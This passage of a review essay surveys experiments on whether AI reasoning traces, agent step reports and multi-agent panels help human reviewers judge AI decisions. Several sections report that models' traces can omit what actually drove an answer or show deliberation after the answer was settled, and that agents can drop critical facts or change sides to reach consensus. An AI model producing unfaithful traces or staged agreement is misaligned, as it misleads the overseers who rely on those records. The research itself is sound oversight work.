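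Contradictions and fallacies can alert readers to a badly written explanation, but a fluent explanation that follows logically from a false premise contains neither. Readers need some way to check the premise, and links to sources can provide one. Kim and colleagues found that clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones, as a useful display should. Sources make a claim easier to check and give readers evidence that the model did not write.

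People still have to look at the evidence. Some participants in *Show me the evidence* looked because they were suspicious, and one said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". An explanation that readers trust may therefore keep them from opening a source that would have shown them a mistake.

In the benefits office, a reviewer can check "income above the limit" only by adding up the deposits again. A list of the deposits the system counted, each linked to its bank entry, would show that it had treated the March payment as monthly income, and the reviewer could confirm this in seconds. The list would not help if the system had overlooked a rule that exempts part of the applicant's income. Every deposit would be genuine and the total would be correct, so only a reviewer who already knew the rule would notice the omission.

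## Experiments with visible model reasoning

Most of the explanations in the previous experiments were written for readers, whether by people or by models. Developers train language models to produce reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that comes before an answer, for a different reason: the answers then tend to be more accurate. Many products also show users the trace, or a text derived from it, as an account of how the model reached its answer.

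### Traces, summaries and indicators

DeepSeek's R1 model shows its full reasoning trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary. ChatGPT usually keeps this summary behind a drop-down menu. An interface can also show only an indicator, such as a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) therefore distinguishes a trace from its representation, the form in which users see it.

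Full traces can be hard to read. Marjanović and Patel (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that R1 tends to return to versions of a problem it has already explored, and that more reasoning can make its answers worse beyond a certain point. A long trace is therefore a poor sign of a careful answer.

Reasoning traces that help a model can also be hard for people to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models on examples that contained R1's raw traces, summaries of them, explanations based on them, or correct derivations from an algorithm. Training on raw traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. But when 100 people each rated one kind of text, the raw traces scored lowest on every measure of interpretability. People rated their understanding of the reasoning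 at 3.46 out of 5 for raw traces and 4.55 for summaries. They also found the raw traces much more mentally demanding (4.65, compared with 2.87).

A model's raw reasoning trace might be safer to show than an ordinary explanation, because nobody wrote it to persuade anyone. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, point out that model reasoning often contains self-checks and signs of inconsistency or doubt, which could help a reader judge how reliable the answer is. But summarizing a trace to make it readable may remove these signs.

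### Information that the AI lacks

Chen, Gao and Liang tested how visible reasoning affects people who have information the AI lacks, as reviewers often do. Their 752 participants played hiring managers. For the first 20 applicants, they saw ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw a rating of personality fit, which represented what a manager learns by meeting someone. A formula determined the correct decision from all three ratings, with the most weight on personality fit. The researchers told participants that the AI never had this rating.

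For each applicant, participants decided on their own, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision but did not find out which ones were correct. Before the recommendation, one group saw only a spinner labelled "AI is thinking", a second read one line of reasoning, and a third read three lines. The spinner ran for as long as the single line took to appear, so a longer wait cannot explain the difference between the first two groups.

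| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participants also knew personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained between the two phases, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups made good use of the personality rating and agreed with the AI less once they had it. But seeing the AI's reasoning raised agreement by only one or two points when participants and the AI had the same information, and by about four when participants knew something important that the AI did not. If the reasoning had helped people decide when to defer to the AI, it should have raised agreement more when both had the same information. Agreement may have risen less in the first phase partly because it was already close to 90%.

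The effect is modest, at less than one additional agreement per person (four percentage points over 20 applicants). The smaller gains in accuracy may also overstate the harm, because they measure improvement from the first phase to the second, and the groups shown reasoning started from a higher level. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first phase, when following the AI was usually sensible. They do not separate agreement with right recommendations from agreement with wrong ones, a distinction needed to calculate over-reliance.

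Participants who read three lines of reasoning agreed with the AI about as often as those who read one. As with the travel sites, whether the system showed its work mattered more than how much it showed.

Participants read a condensed version of the trace from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers had a language model write. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons that supported the final decision, told as if the writer were working it out in the moment. In one example, the text recommends rejecting an applicant because the company had once turned down someone with the same experience and better education. Condensing the trace this way probably removed any doubts in the original, so the experiment tested a one-sided argument in the style of live thinking. That may be close to what commercial products show, as the researchers intended, but people might react differently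 to a trace in which the model visibly hesitates.

### Trust and performance

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, asked 559 people to solve ten LSAT-style logic problems with help from an AI that answered five correctly. One group saw only the AI's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third had to read the full trace before pressing a button to reveal the answer.

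| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| How interesting and exciting the tool was (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

The comparison between answers and summaries is more informative because both came from OpenAI's GPT-5. Summaries raised trust by about 0.3 standard deviations without improving performance. They may still have influenced people's decisions, since Fernandes and colleagues report only total scores, which would not show an equal rise in acceptance of right and wrong answers.

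People who saw full traces solved fewer problems, but the traces came from a different model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5's full traces are hidden. The researchers chose problems on which both models had the same score, so less accurate advice does not explain the difference. Less readable reasoning could explain it, as could the extra step needed to see the answer. The experiment therefore cannot show that a full trace is worse than a summary of the same reasoning.

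In their written comments, 35% of people in the full-trace group described using the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 28% in the summary group. About 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group described working out their own answer and comparing it with the AI's reasoning. Some people found the full traces a burden, and one of them complained that they were "so incredibly long".

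All three groups overestimated their own performance, by an average of 1.7 to 2.4 problems. People were slightly more confident in correct answers than in incorrect ones, but neither summaries nor full traces widened this gap. Overestimation was more closely associated with how stimulating people found the tool than with how much they trusted it. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a stimulating display could make reviewers surer of their own judgment without changing their opinion of the AI.

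Visible thinking can also affect how much a chatbot seems to care. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people sought help from chatbots that either showed their thinking or didn't. They described the chatbot that showed no thinking as unengaging and less warm, and thought it made little effort. This resembles the effect of watching a travel site search, although here people also judged how interested the chatbot was in them.

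The results of *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* are more favourable to traces than its abstract suggests. The researchers recruited five groups of 25 high school graduates, who could follow problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam but generally not solve them. Each person judged whether R1's answers to eight of these problems were correct, and half of the answers were wrong.

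| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.06 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.21 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.15 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.16 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.21 |

People who saw reasoning traces accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only answers, but they accepted right answers much more often. The researchers nevertheless conclude that traces made people accept answers whether or not they were correct. At face value, the results suggest that traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as arguments for and against the answer did. But each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so the improvement could be due to chance.

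People's reactions to individual traces show clearer signs of persuasion. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, but when people found a trace helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgments were correct. The researchers did not control which traces people found helpful, so other differences between the problems may explain part of this gap.

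### Finding errors in a trace

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice errors inserted into a model's reasoning. Each of the 800 participants saw an image and a description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact. In the rest, they removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

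Participants reported an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of the intact texts, so removing a step raised the rate by 24 percentage points. Some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to mention. No group saw the verdict alone, so the experiment does not show whether people would have been better off without the reasoning.

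People who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as people who read intact reasoning (3.12 versus 3.23 out of 7). Those who reported the error trusted it much less (1.99). Noticing the error may have lowered their trust, but people who already disagreed with the verdict may also have looked harder for mistakes.

Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined six models' reasoning without inserting any errors. As checkers, the same models also missed many omissions, catching between 30% and 68% of those the researchers had inserted, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Asking a checker specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but it then also reported errors in half of the intact texts. The overlooked exemption in the benefits office is an omission.

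People reported errors less often when the wording was more confident. They reported an error in 50% of texts with hedged wording, 47% with neutral wording and 41% with confident wording. These averages appear to include texts without errors, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors (the criterion c in signal detection) without making them worse at detecting them (d′). Agreement with the verdict and reported trust barely changed, so neither measure would have revealed the effect.

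The layout of the reasoning may also matter. Lim, Shin and Hong compared six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logical questions. Some listed the steps in order, while others first set out a plan, divided the question into smaller ones or filled in a general template. Another showed the reasoning behind the most common answer among several attempts. All 50 participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, saw all six formats.

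| Format | Errors located | False alarms on correct traces | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Steps in order | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Most common answer of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check simpler ones better. The evidence on checking is stronger. People found nearly all the errors in ordinary steps but little more than half of those in plans, a large gap even for a small study. The two most popular formats were nearly tied, with 13 people choosing plans and 11 choosing ordinary steps. Each participant checked one trace per format, and about half the traces contained an error, so the lowest and highest false alarm rates correspond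 to about two and five people. The tests also differed between formats, because only two formats had errors in their factual questions.

People located errors much more often here than they reported them in the moral reasoning experiment. This may be because each participant saw six versions of the same problem, some correct and some flawed, and could notice where they differed. A benefits reviewer would not have that help, because they see one trace per refusal. The errors may also have been easier to find because they were incorrect calculations and false premises, which appear in the text, unlike a missing step.

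### Displayed steps of an agent's work

AI agents carry out tasks in several steps, such as searching a mailbox and then planning a route, and their displays can report these actions as well as reasoning. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) describe wide differences among current products. The coding tool Cursor works almost silently and offers details on demand, Manus narrates each step, and Perplexity previews its steps but withholds intermediate results.

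Kirmayr and colleagues tested two such displays with 45 employees of a car company, who sat in a mock-up car and made requests to a voice assistant. In one task, the assistant had to find a contact, look up the address in an email, check the battery and add a charging stop if necessary. One version showed "I am planning" and stayed silent until it gave the full result. The other announced its plan and the result of each step, then gave a short summary. Both versions took 26 seconds for shorter tasks and 45 for longer ones.

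Participants rated the version that reported its steps about 1.2 points faster on a seven-point scale, a large effect. They also trusted it slightly more (0.3 points, p = .042). Their average task load was lower, mainly because they were less frustrated, although the researchers had expected the extra messages to make the task more demanding. The comparison did not include a version with simple progress signals such as "working on it", so it cannot show whether the content of the messages mattered or only the signal that something was happening.

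The responses were scripted and the assistant never made a mistake, so these results don't measure over-reliance. In real use, the steps could help users catch mistakes. A driver who hears "I have found Lukas Bergheim in your contacts" can object if they meant a different Bergheim. The same information might be easier to miss at the end of a longer message. Unlike much of a reasoning trace, this statement describes an action whose result the user can recognise as right or wrong.

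In interviews, participants generally wanted detailed reports at first and fewer once the assistant had proved reliable. One said, "With more trust, it can say less". They still wanted confirmation before high-stakes actions, such as sending emails. Reducing reports over time would spare people many interruptions, but it would also hide the assistant's steps when users had become least inclined to check them. An error that appeared after months of reliable service would be particularly easy to miss.

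### Faithfulness

A reasoning trace is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the model's answer. Even a careful reader may be checking a trace that is not faithful. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's step-by-step explanations can misrepresent why it gave its answer. Later researchers gave models hints and found that the traces sometimes left out hints the models had used. A reader cannot find these omissions by checking the stated steps, since all of them may be correct.

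A trace can also continue after the model's internal state already points to the final answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured how often this happens in nine open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. They used a technique called the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activations into probabilities for possible words. At the end of each step, they recorded the probability of the correct answer and counted the model as committed to it if this exceeded 30%. They then checked whether the written trace had stated the answer by that point, and calculated

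agreement = steps where internal commitment and written answer match ÷ all steps

A step counts as a match if the model is committed and the text has given the answer, or if neither is the case. The match rate averaged 61.9% across seven sets of reasoning problems. It varied by task, from 91% for one model on symbolic logic to 4% for another on planning problems.

The most common mismatch, 58% of those detected, was text that continued to show deliberation after the internal signal had largely stopped changing. Li and colleagues examined 314 traces with such passages and found that the committed answer never changed during them. Replacing this text also had almost no effect on the accuracy of the final answers. A reader could therefore see the model apparently weighing alternatives in text that made no difference to the outcome.

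These measurements concern when a model reaches its answer, which is only one aspect of faithfulness. A proof can be valid even if the mathematician saw the solution before writing it out. The method also tracks the probability of the correct answer, so it reveals less about how models reach wrong answers, which matter most to a reviewer. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the figures may not apply to the larger models behind commercial chatbots. Outsiders cannot easily test those models because the method requires access to internal activations. Users who see only a summary of the trace may also miss parts that affected the answer.

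Readers are poor at identifying which steps in a reasoning trace influence later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) determined which steps had this influence by testing what happened when a step was different, then asked people to pick them out. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where people largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time.

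People's sense of having understood the process is also unreliable. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, participants said in 57% of cases that R1's own trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said the same of the one-sided arguments in 83% of cases, although a different model had written those arguments after seeing the answer.

How much faithfulness matters depends on what the reader uses the trace for. If a trace in the benefits office adds up an applicant's deposits and compares the total with the income limit, the reviewer can check the sum against the bank records and the rules. A complete argument that passes this check supports the refusal even if the system reached it in some other way. But the reviewer cannot tell from the argument whether the system ignored the applicant's nationality or will apply the same rule to the next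 applicant.

Reviewers who do not check the argument may instead treat the trace as evidence of a careful procedure. That inference depends on the trace being faithful. A passage about whether the March payment was a one-off is reassuring only if the answer could have changed the decision. If the refusal was already settled when the model produced the passage, the reviewer is crediting the system with deliberation that did not affect the applicant's case.

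## Experiments with several AI advisers

A reasoning trace gives a reviewer one model's account of a decision. When three agents discuss a refusal and all endorse it, the reviewer also learns that they agree. Agreement can be good evidence that an answer is right, but how good depends on how independently the agents reached that answer.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose three advisers answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7³) and all three are wrong in 2.7% (0.3³). They therefore agree in 37% of cases and are right in 92.7% of those cases (34.3 ÷ 37).

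Now suppose that in half the cases, the advisers all repeat one source, which is also right 70% of the time. They then agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

| How often the advisers repeat one source | Cases in which all three agree | Accuracy when all three agree | Accuracy of the majority in all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 37% | 92.7% | 78.4% |
| Half the time | 68.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
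| Always | 100% | 70% | 70% |

A reviewer who sees three endorsements cannot tell which row applies.

The same arithmetic applies when advisers disagree. If three independent advisers split two to one, the dissenter cancels out one member of the majority, and the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. Among five such advisers, a four-to-one majority is right 92.7% of the time, the same as a unanimous panel of three, because the majority's accuracy depends only on its margin.

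### How independent language models are

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on standard tests and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so in 99.9% of such cases, although neither company has publicly described a connection between them. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing advisers with more accurate ones may make them less independent.

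*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of human forecasters. In the copying example, the correlation between two advisers' errors equals the share of cases in which they repeat one source. If these correlations applied to advisers who are each right 70% of the time, three models that agreed would be right about 72% of the time, and three people who agreed, 81% to 87%. These estimates are rough because forecasts are probabilities, and a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

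Shared mistakes also limit the accuracy of a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote could not identify which one. Weaker models among the 15 may explain part of the gap between the vote and the best model. To use the best model instead, an office would have to know in advance which one it was.

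These figures compare different models. A system can also run all its agents on one model and give each a different role, such as "auditor" or "legal expert". The agents then sound like separate specialists but have the same gaps in their knowledge.

### Whether discussion improves answers

Models that start with the same gaps in knowledge might still correct each other's occasional errors. In a typical multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, often over several rounds. Early studies found that debate was more accurate than asking one model. However, *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of the gain to taking a majority vote, which requires no discussion.

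Its argument rests on a mathematical model in which each agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each answer. When an agent hears another agent's answer, it adds a ball of the colour for that answer. Suppose an agent's urn contains seven balls for the right answer and three for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 70%. If the other agent is also right 70% of the time, the belief rises to 8/11 (73%) with a probability of 0.7 and falls to 7/11 (64%) with a probability of 0.3. The average is still 70%. A process like this, whose expected next value equals its present value, is called a martingale. In this model, discussion changes individual agents' beliefs but does not make them more accurate on average.

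Real agents can do better if they give more weight to good answers than to bad ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate improves beliefs on average if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more likely to be correct. It also recommends starting with more varied answers, so that at least one is more likely to be correct. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the urn model with a theory that identifies conditions under which debate outperforms a vote.

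In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate among copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved little on a vote, while copies of the newer Qwen3-4B kept improving on the vote from round to round. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had teams of models solve logic puzzles in which some characters lie. The models discussed one character at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion. Success depended mainly on how well the individual models reasoned and how diverse the team was. Pressure from the majority discouraged models from making corrections on their own, although effective teams sometimes overturned a wrong consensus.

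Even when discussion does not reduce accuracy, it can make agreement less informative. Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time start out unanimous in 37% of cases. If they then talk until everyone accepts the majority's answer, they agree in every case and are right 78.4% of the time. That answer is right 92.7% of the time when the first vote was unanimous and 70% of the time when it was two to one, but a reader who sees only the final consensus cannot tell which kind of case it is. The advisers' first votes, cast before they read each other's answers, would be more useful to a reviewer.

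Agents may also reach agreement by dropping the details that divided them. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave agents different facts and opposing positions on ethical dilemmas and news stories, then checked which facts still appeared in the agents' messages after each round. After three rounds, GPT-4.1 agents had dropped up to 72% of the facts that could change how someone judged the issue, while Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 agents had dropped between 22% and 38%. These percentages are approximate because human checkers disagreed fairly often about which facts were critical. A reviewer who read only the conclusion would miss the dropped facts, although they would still appear near the top of a full transcript.

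An agent's influence on the group can also have little to do with its reasons. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 discussions in which agents representing simulated people divided a budget among AI safety priorities. Agents moved the result closer to the preferences of the person they represented when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Telling them to argue with structured logic rather than personal stories made no detectable difference. In an earlier test, in which the agents wrote policy statements, every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed.

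The record of a discussion can still be useful. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, scored debates on features such as whether agents responded to one another and whether one agent dominated. On questions with known answers, higher scores were associated with correct conclusions, especially when agents overturned an initially wrong majority. The scores also matched people's preferences among debates better than consensus did. But under one of the measures, an agent counts as responsive when it switches to an answer with more support in the group and gives a good justification. An agent talked out of a correct minority view could therefore score well, and a reader might be equally impressed by its open-mindedness.

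### Unanimous and divided panels

Tsuchiya and Baba tested how people use AI panels on questions that have a right answer. In their main experiment, 260 people in Japan each judged 50 cases of one kind. They predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. On their own, the participants were right 64% of the time.

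The advisers were decision trees, simple models that sort cases through a series of questions, and each was 70% accurate. GPT-4o turned the main factors behind each prediction into a short explanation. Participants gave a first answer, read the advisers' predictions and explanations one after another, and answered again. No adviser received or responded to another's output.

The number of advisers mattered little. In the income task, people with three advisers were more accurate than people with one (73.7% compared with 70.6%), and there was a similar gain in the dating task. Accuracy did not differ significantly in the recidivism task, and five advisers were no better than three in any task. RAIR and RSR did not differ significantly between panel sizes.

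Agreement within the panel mattered much more. The table gives RAIR and RSR for panels of three advisers, relative to the majority's answer. The last column is 1 − RSR.

| Task and panel | RAIR | RSR | Switched to a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, unanimous | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Income, one dissents | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Recidivism, unanimous | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Recidivism, one dissents | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
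| Dating, unanimous | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Dating, one dissents | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

In the income task, participants whose first answer was right kept it against a wrong majority 60% of the time when one adviser dissented, but 21% when the panel was unanimous. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Unanimity raised the rate of switching to right majorities by 22 to 44 percentage points and to wrong ones by 33 to 39, but it did not make people better at telling the two apart. People who initially disagreed with the panel followed right and wrong majorities at similar rates, whether it was unanimous or divided.

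In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiments, the trees' own predictions determined which panels agreed, so the unanimous and split cases differ in more than the number of dissenters. When every tree makes the same mistake, the person's profile probably points strongly to the wrong answer, and the participants who first answered correctly may have been less sure. Wrong unanimous panels were also uncommon. In the recidivism task, RSR for unanimous panels varied between participants by almost as much as a proportion can (a standard deviation of 0.51), which suggests that many participants saw only one or two such cases. A cleaner test would use the same cases and add or remove a dissenter at random.

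The next table shows how often people who first disagreed with the majority switched to its answer, whether the majority was right or wrong. It helps explain why panel size had so little effect on average.

| Advisers | Income | Recidivism | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three, unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three, one dissents | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five, unanimous | 88% | 67% | 65% |
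| Five, one dissents | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five, two dissent | 30% | 21% | 28% |

People followed unanimous panels more often than they followed a single adviser, but they followed divided panels less often, unless only one of five advisers dissented. Across 50 cases, the two effects largely cancelled out.

The table also suggests that people respond to dissent as well as to the margin. In all three tasks, they switched less often for a four-to-one majority than for a unanimous panel of three, although the two would be equally reliable if the advisers were independent. They also followed a three-to-two majority less often than a single adviser. These comparisons involve different participants and cases. Some of this caution may be justified, because cases that divide the advisers are probably harder, which would make the majority less reliable than 70%.

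People's accuracy improved after they consulted a panel of five advisers with one dissenter. When two advisers dissented, people's accuracy did not improve and their confidence usually fell. Some said disagreement among the advisers confused them. In a follow-up with 88 people, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone, which had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

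### Why some deference is rational

A person who gives way to a unanimous panel is not necessarily yielding to social pressure. Agreement is evidence, and someone who ignored it would make more mistakes. When a panel contradicts a person whose mistakes are independent of the panel's,

odds that the panel is right = odds that such a panel is right in general × odds that the person is wrong

The first term is 34.3 ÷ 2.7, or 12.7, for a unanimous panel of three independent advisers. The second is 0.36 ÷ 0.64, or 0.56, for someone who is right 64% of the time. The product is 7.1, so the panel has an 88% chance of being right. If one adviser dissents, the majority's chance of being right falls to 57%. People who defer more to unanimous panels than to split ones are therefore responding in the right direction.

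How far people should defer to advisers who disagree with them depends on their own judgment and on how independent the advisers are. Someone with good reason to be 90% sure of an answer should still narrowly prefer a different answer given by three independent advisers, because the advisers have a 59% chance of being right. But if the advisers repeat one source half the time, that chance falls to 26%, and the person should keep their own answer. A reviewer who has noticed the deposit in March may be in this position.

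In the income task, people probably deferred too much. They were already highly accurate on the cases where the panel agreed. When they disagreed with a unanimous panel of three, they switched 84% of the time, although the panel was right in only about half of these disagreements. Their final answers were right 57% of the time overall, 90% when the panel was right and 21% when it was wrong, which implies the panel was right about half the time. In the other two tasks, unanimous panels seem to have been right in most disagreements, and people's accuracy rose after they saw the advice.

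Participants described both kinds of influence. One treated agreement as evidence, writing that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Another wrote, "I felt I had to go along". On average, people reported little pressure from the advisers, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. In every task, they also grew more confident after unanimous advice, so a reviewer who deferred to a wrong panel might not feel any doubt.

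### The same arguments from more agents

More advisers usually bring more arguments, which makes it hard to tell whether people respond to the arguments or to the number of advisers. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, separated the two by keeping the arguments the same. In their experiment, 94 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. A single agent presented all the arguments, while agents in larger groups took turns presenting them. The agents supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other.

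People who disagreed with the agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position on a six-point scale when there were three agents, but 0.16 points away from it when there was one. Five agents did not have a significantly larger effect than one, perhaps because some people resisted what felt like an organised campaign. People who agreed with the agents ended up with more extreme views after talking to five of them than after talking to three.

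People also felt more pressure to agree with a group of agents than with one. On one topic, they rated this pressure at 3.7 out of 7 with five agents and 2.9 with one. The host, another AI agent, pointed out when the others agreed, and one participant said they felt like "the odd one out". Another compared the agents to a high school clique. Age may explain part of the difference, because people assigned five agents were about seven years younger on average than the others, and younger people in that group reported more pressure.

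People did not report that larger groups influenced them more as a source of information. Song and colleagues suggest that users see several AI agents as one system repeating itself, which would be sensible because models' errors are strongly correlated. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants, by contrast, treated agreement as a sign that an answer was correct. The tasks may explain the difference, since a question about income has a right answer and a question about whether to allow self-driving cars mostly does not. Song and colleagues also relied on people's own accounts of what influenced them, which may be incomplete.

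Initial scepticism towards AI may also fade. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had mixed groups of people and AI agents describe an abstract shape over 40 rounds. People at first resisted wording they thought came from an AI, but gradually gave in as it became the group's usual wording.

### Dissent and changes of mind

Advisers in a discussion can also switch positions while the user watches. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, randomly assigned 127 people in the UK and US to one of three conditions, each a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. The diffusion condition started the same way, but one supporter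 joined the opponent in the third of four rounds and the other in the fourth.

Each participant discussed one factual statement and one question of values, and rated their opinion and confidence before the chat and after each round. The differences were clearest for factual statements. People facing a majority changed their opinions fastest and most, by 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations more than people in the diffusion condition, who watched dissent spread. People facing a single opponent changed least. Midway through the chat, people facing a majority were more confident than those facing a single opponent. By the end, people in the diffusion condition were also more confident than those facing a single opponent, by about 0.8 standard deviations.

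Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement feels like accumulating evidence even when no new information appears. That would be a serious problem for transcripts, which often end in agreement. But their experiment cannot establish this, because three opponents also write more counterarguments than one, and the agents composed their own messages. The measure of opinion change also counts movement away from the agents as well as toward them. The researchers did not report whether people's final answers were more accurate.

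Some participants dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and found the dissenter more independent. When an agent changed sides without explanation, some became more confident, but others suspected that someone had orchestrated the discussion. A convincing transcript would therefore need to include a reason for each change of mind, whether or not it was the real reason.

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, staged a change of mind by an AI agent. They recruited 480 people in Japan for a chat in which one agent argued for healthier eating. Some people chatted with this agent alone. For others, a second agent joined the chat and at first raised doubts, as an ordinary participant might. In the third of five turns, it either adopted the first agent's view or remained unconvinced.

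People changed their own attitudes more when the second agent changed its position, and most of all when they had chatted with it beforehand. Their acceptance rose at the moment the agent agreed. An agent that stayed unconvinced reduced attitude change. The software made the agent agree by switching its instructions at the third turn, regardless of how good the arguments had been. The persuader was also broadly right about the topic, so the experiment does not show that people would make a mistake by following an agent that had changed its position.

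The benefits office transcript has the same structure. One agent asks about the March payment, then endorses the refusal although nobody has answered the question. A reviewer with the same doubt sees the agent drop it. An agent that kept asking for documents would have been more useful, because it would have shown the reviewer that the question was still unanswered.

### The missing comparison

These experiments mostly show people several opinions side by side or place them in a conversation with agents that try to influence them. A reviewer who reads a transcript instead sees agents that have settled the case among themselves and are not addressing the reviewer. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to see the same verdict either alone or with a transcript of the agents conferring. Researchers have tested debates in which two AIs argue for opposite answers in front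 of a judge, but these debates are meant to expose disagreement rather than report a consensus.

To isolate the effect of discussion, an experiment would also need a third group that sees the agents' separate votes without the transcript. If the votes alone raised acceptance as much as the transcript did, people would be responding to the number of agents that agreed. If the transcript raised it more, the difference would come from the discussion, and researchers could use planted errors to test whether the discussion helped people judge the verdict or only made them more willing to accept it. Researchers can't answer these questions by combining existing results, because a discussion might reveal a weak point that separate votes would hide, or make it seem that the agents had dealt with it.

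The closest experiment concerns people whose interests a decision is supposed to represent. In a preregistered study, Anthis and colleagues tested three ways of dividing an AI safety budget with 746 people. In one, participants joined a discussion with four agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in a discussion among agents. In the third, an AI interviewed them and wrote the budget on its own.

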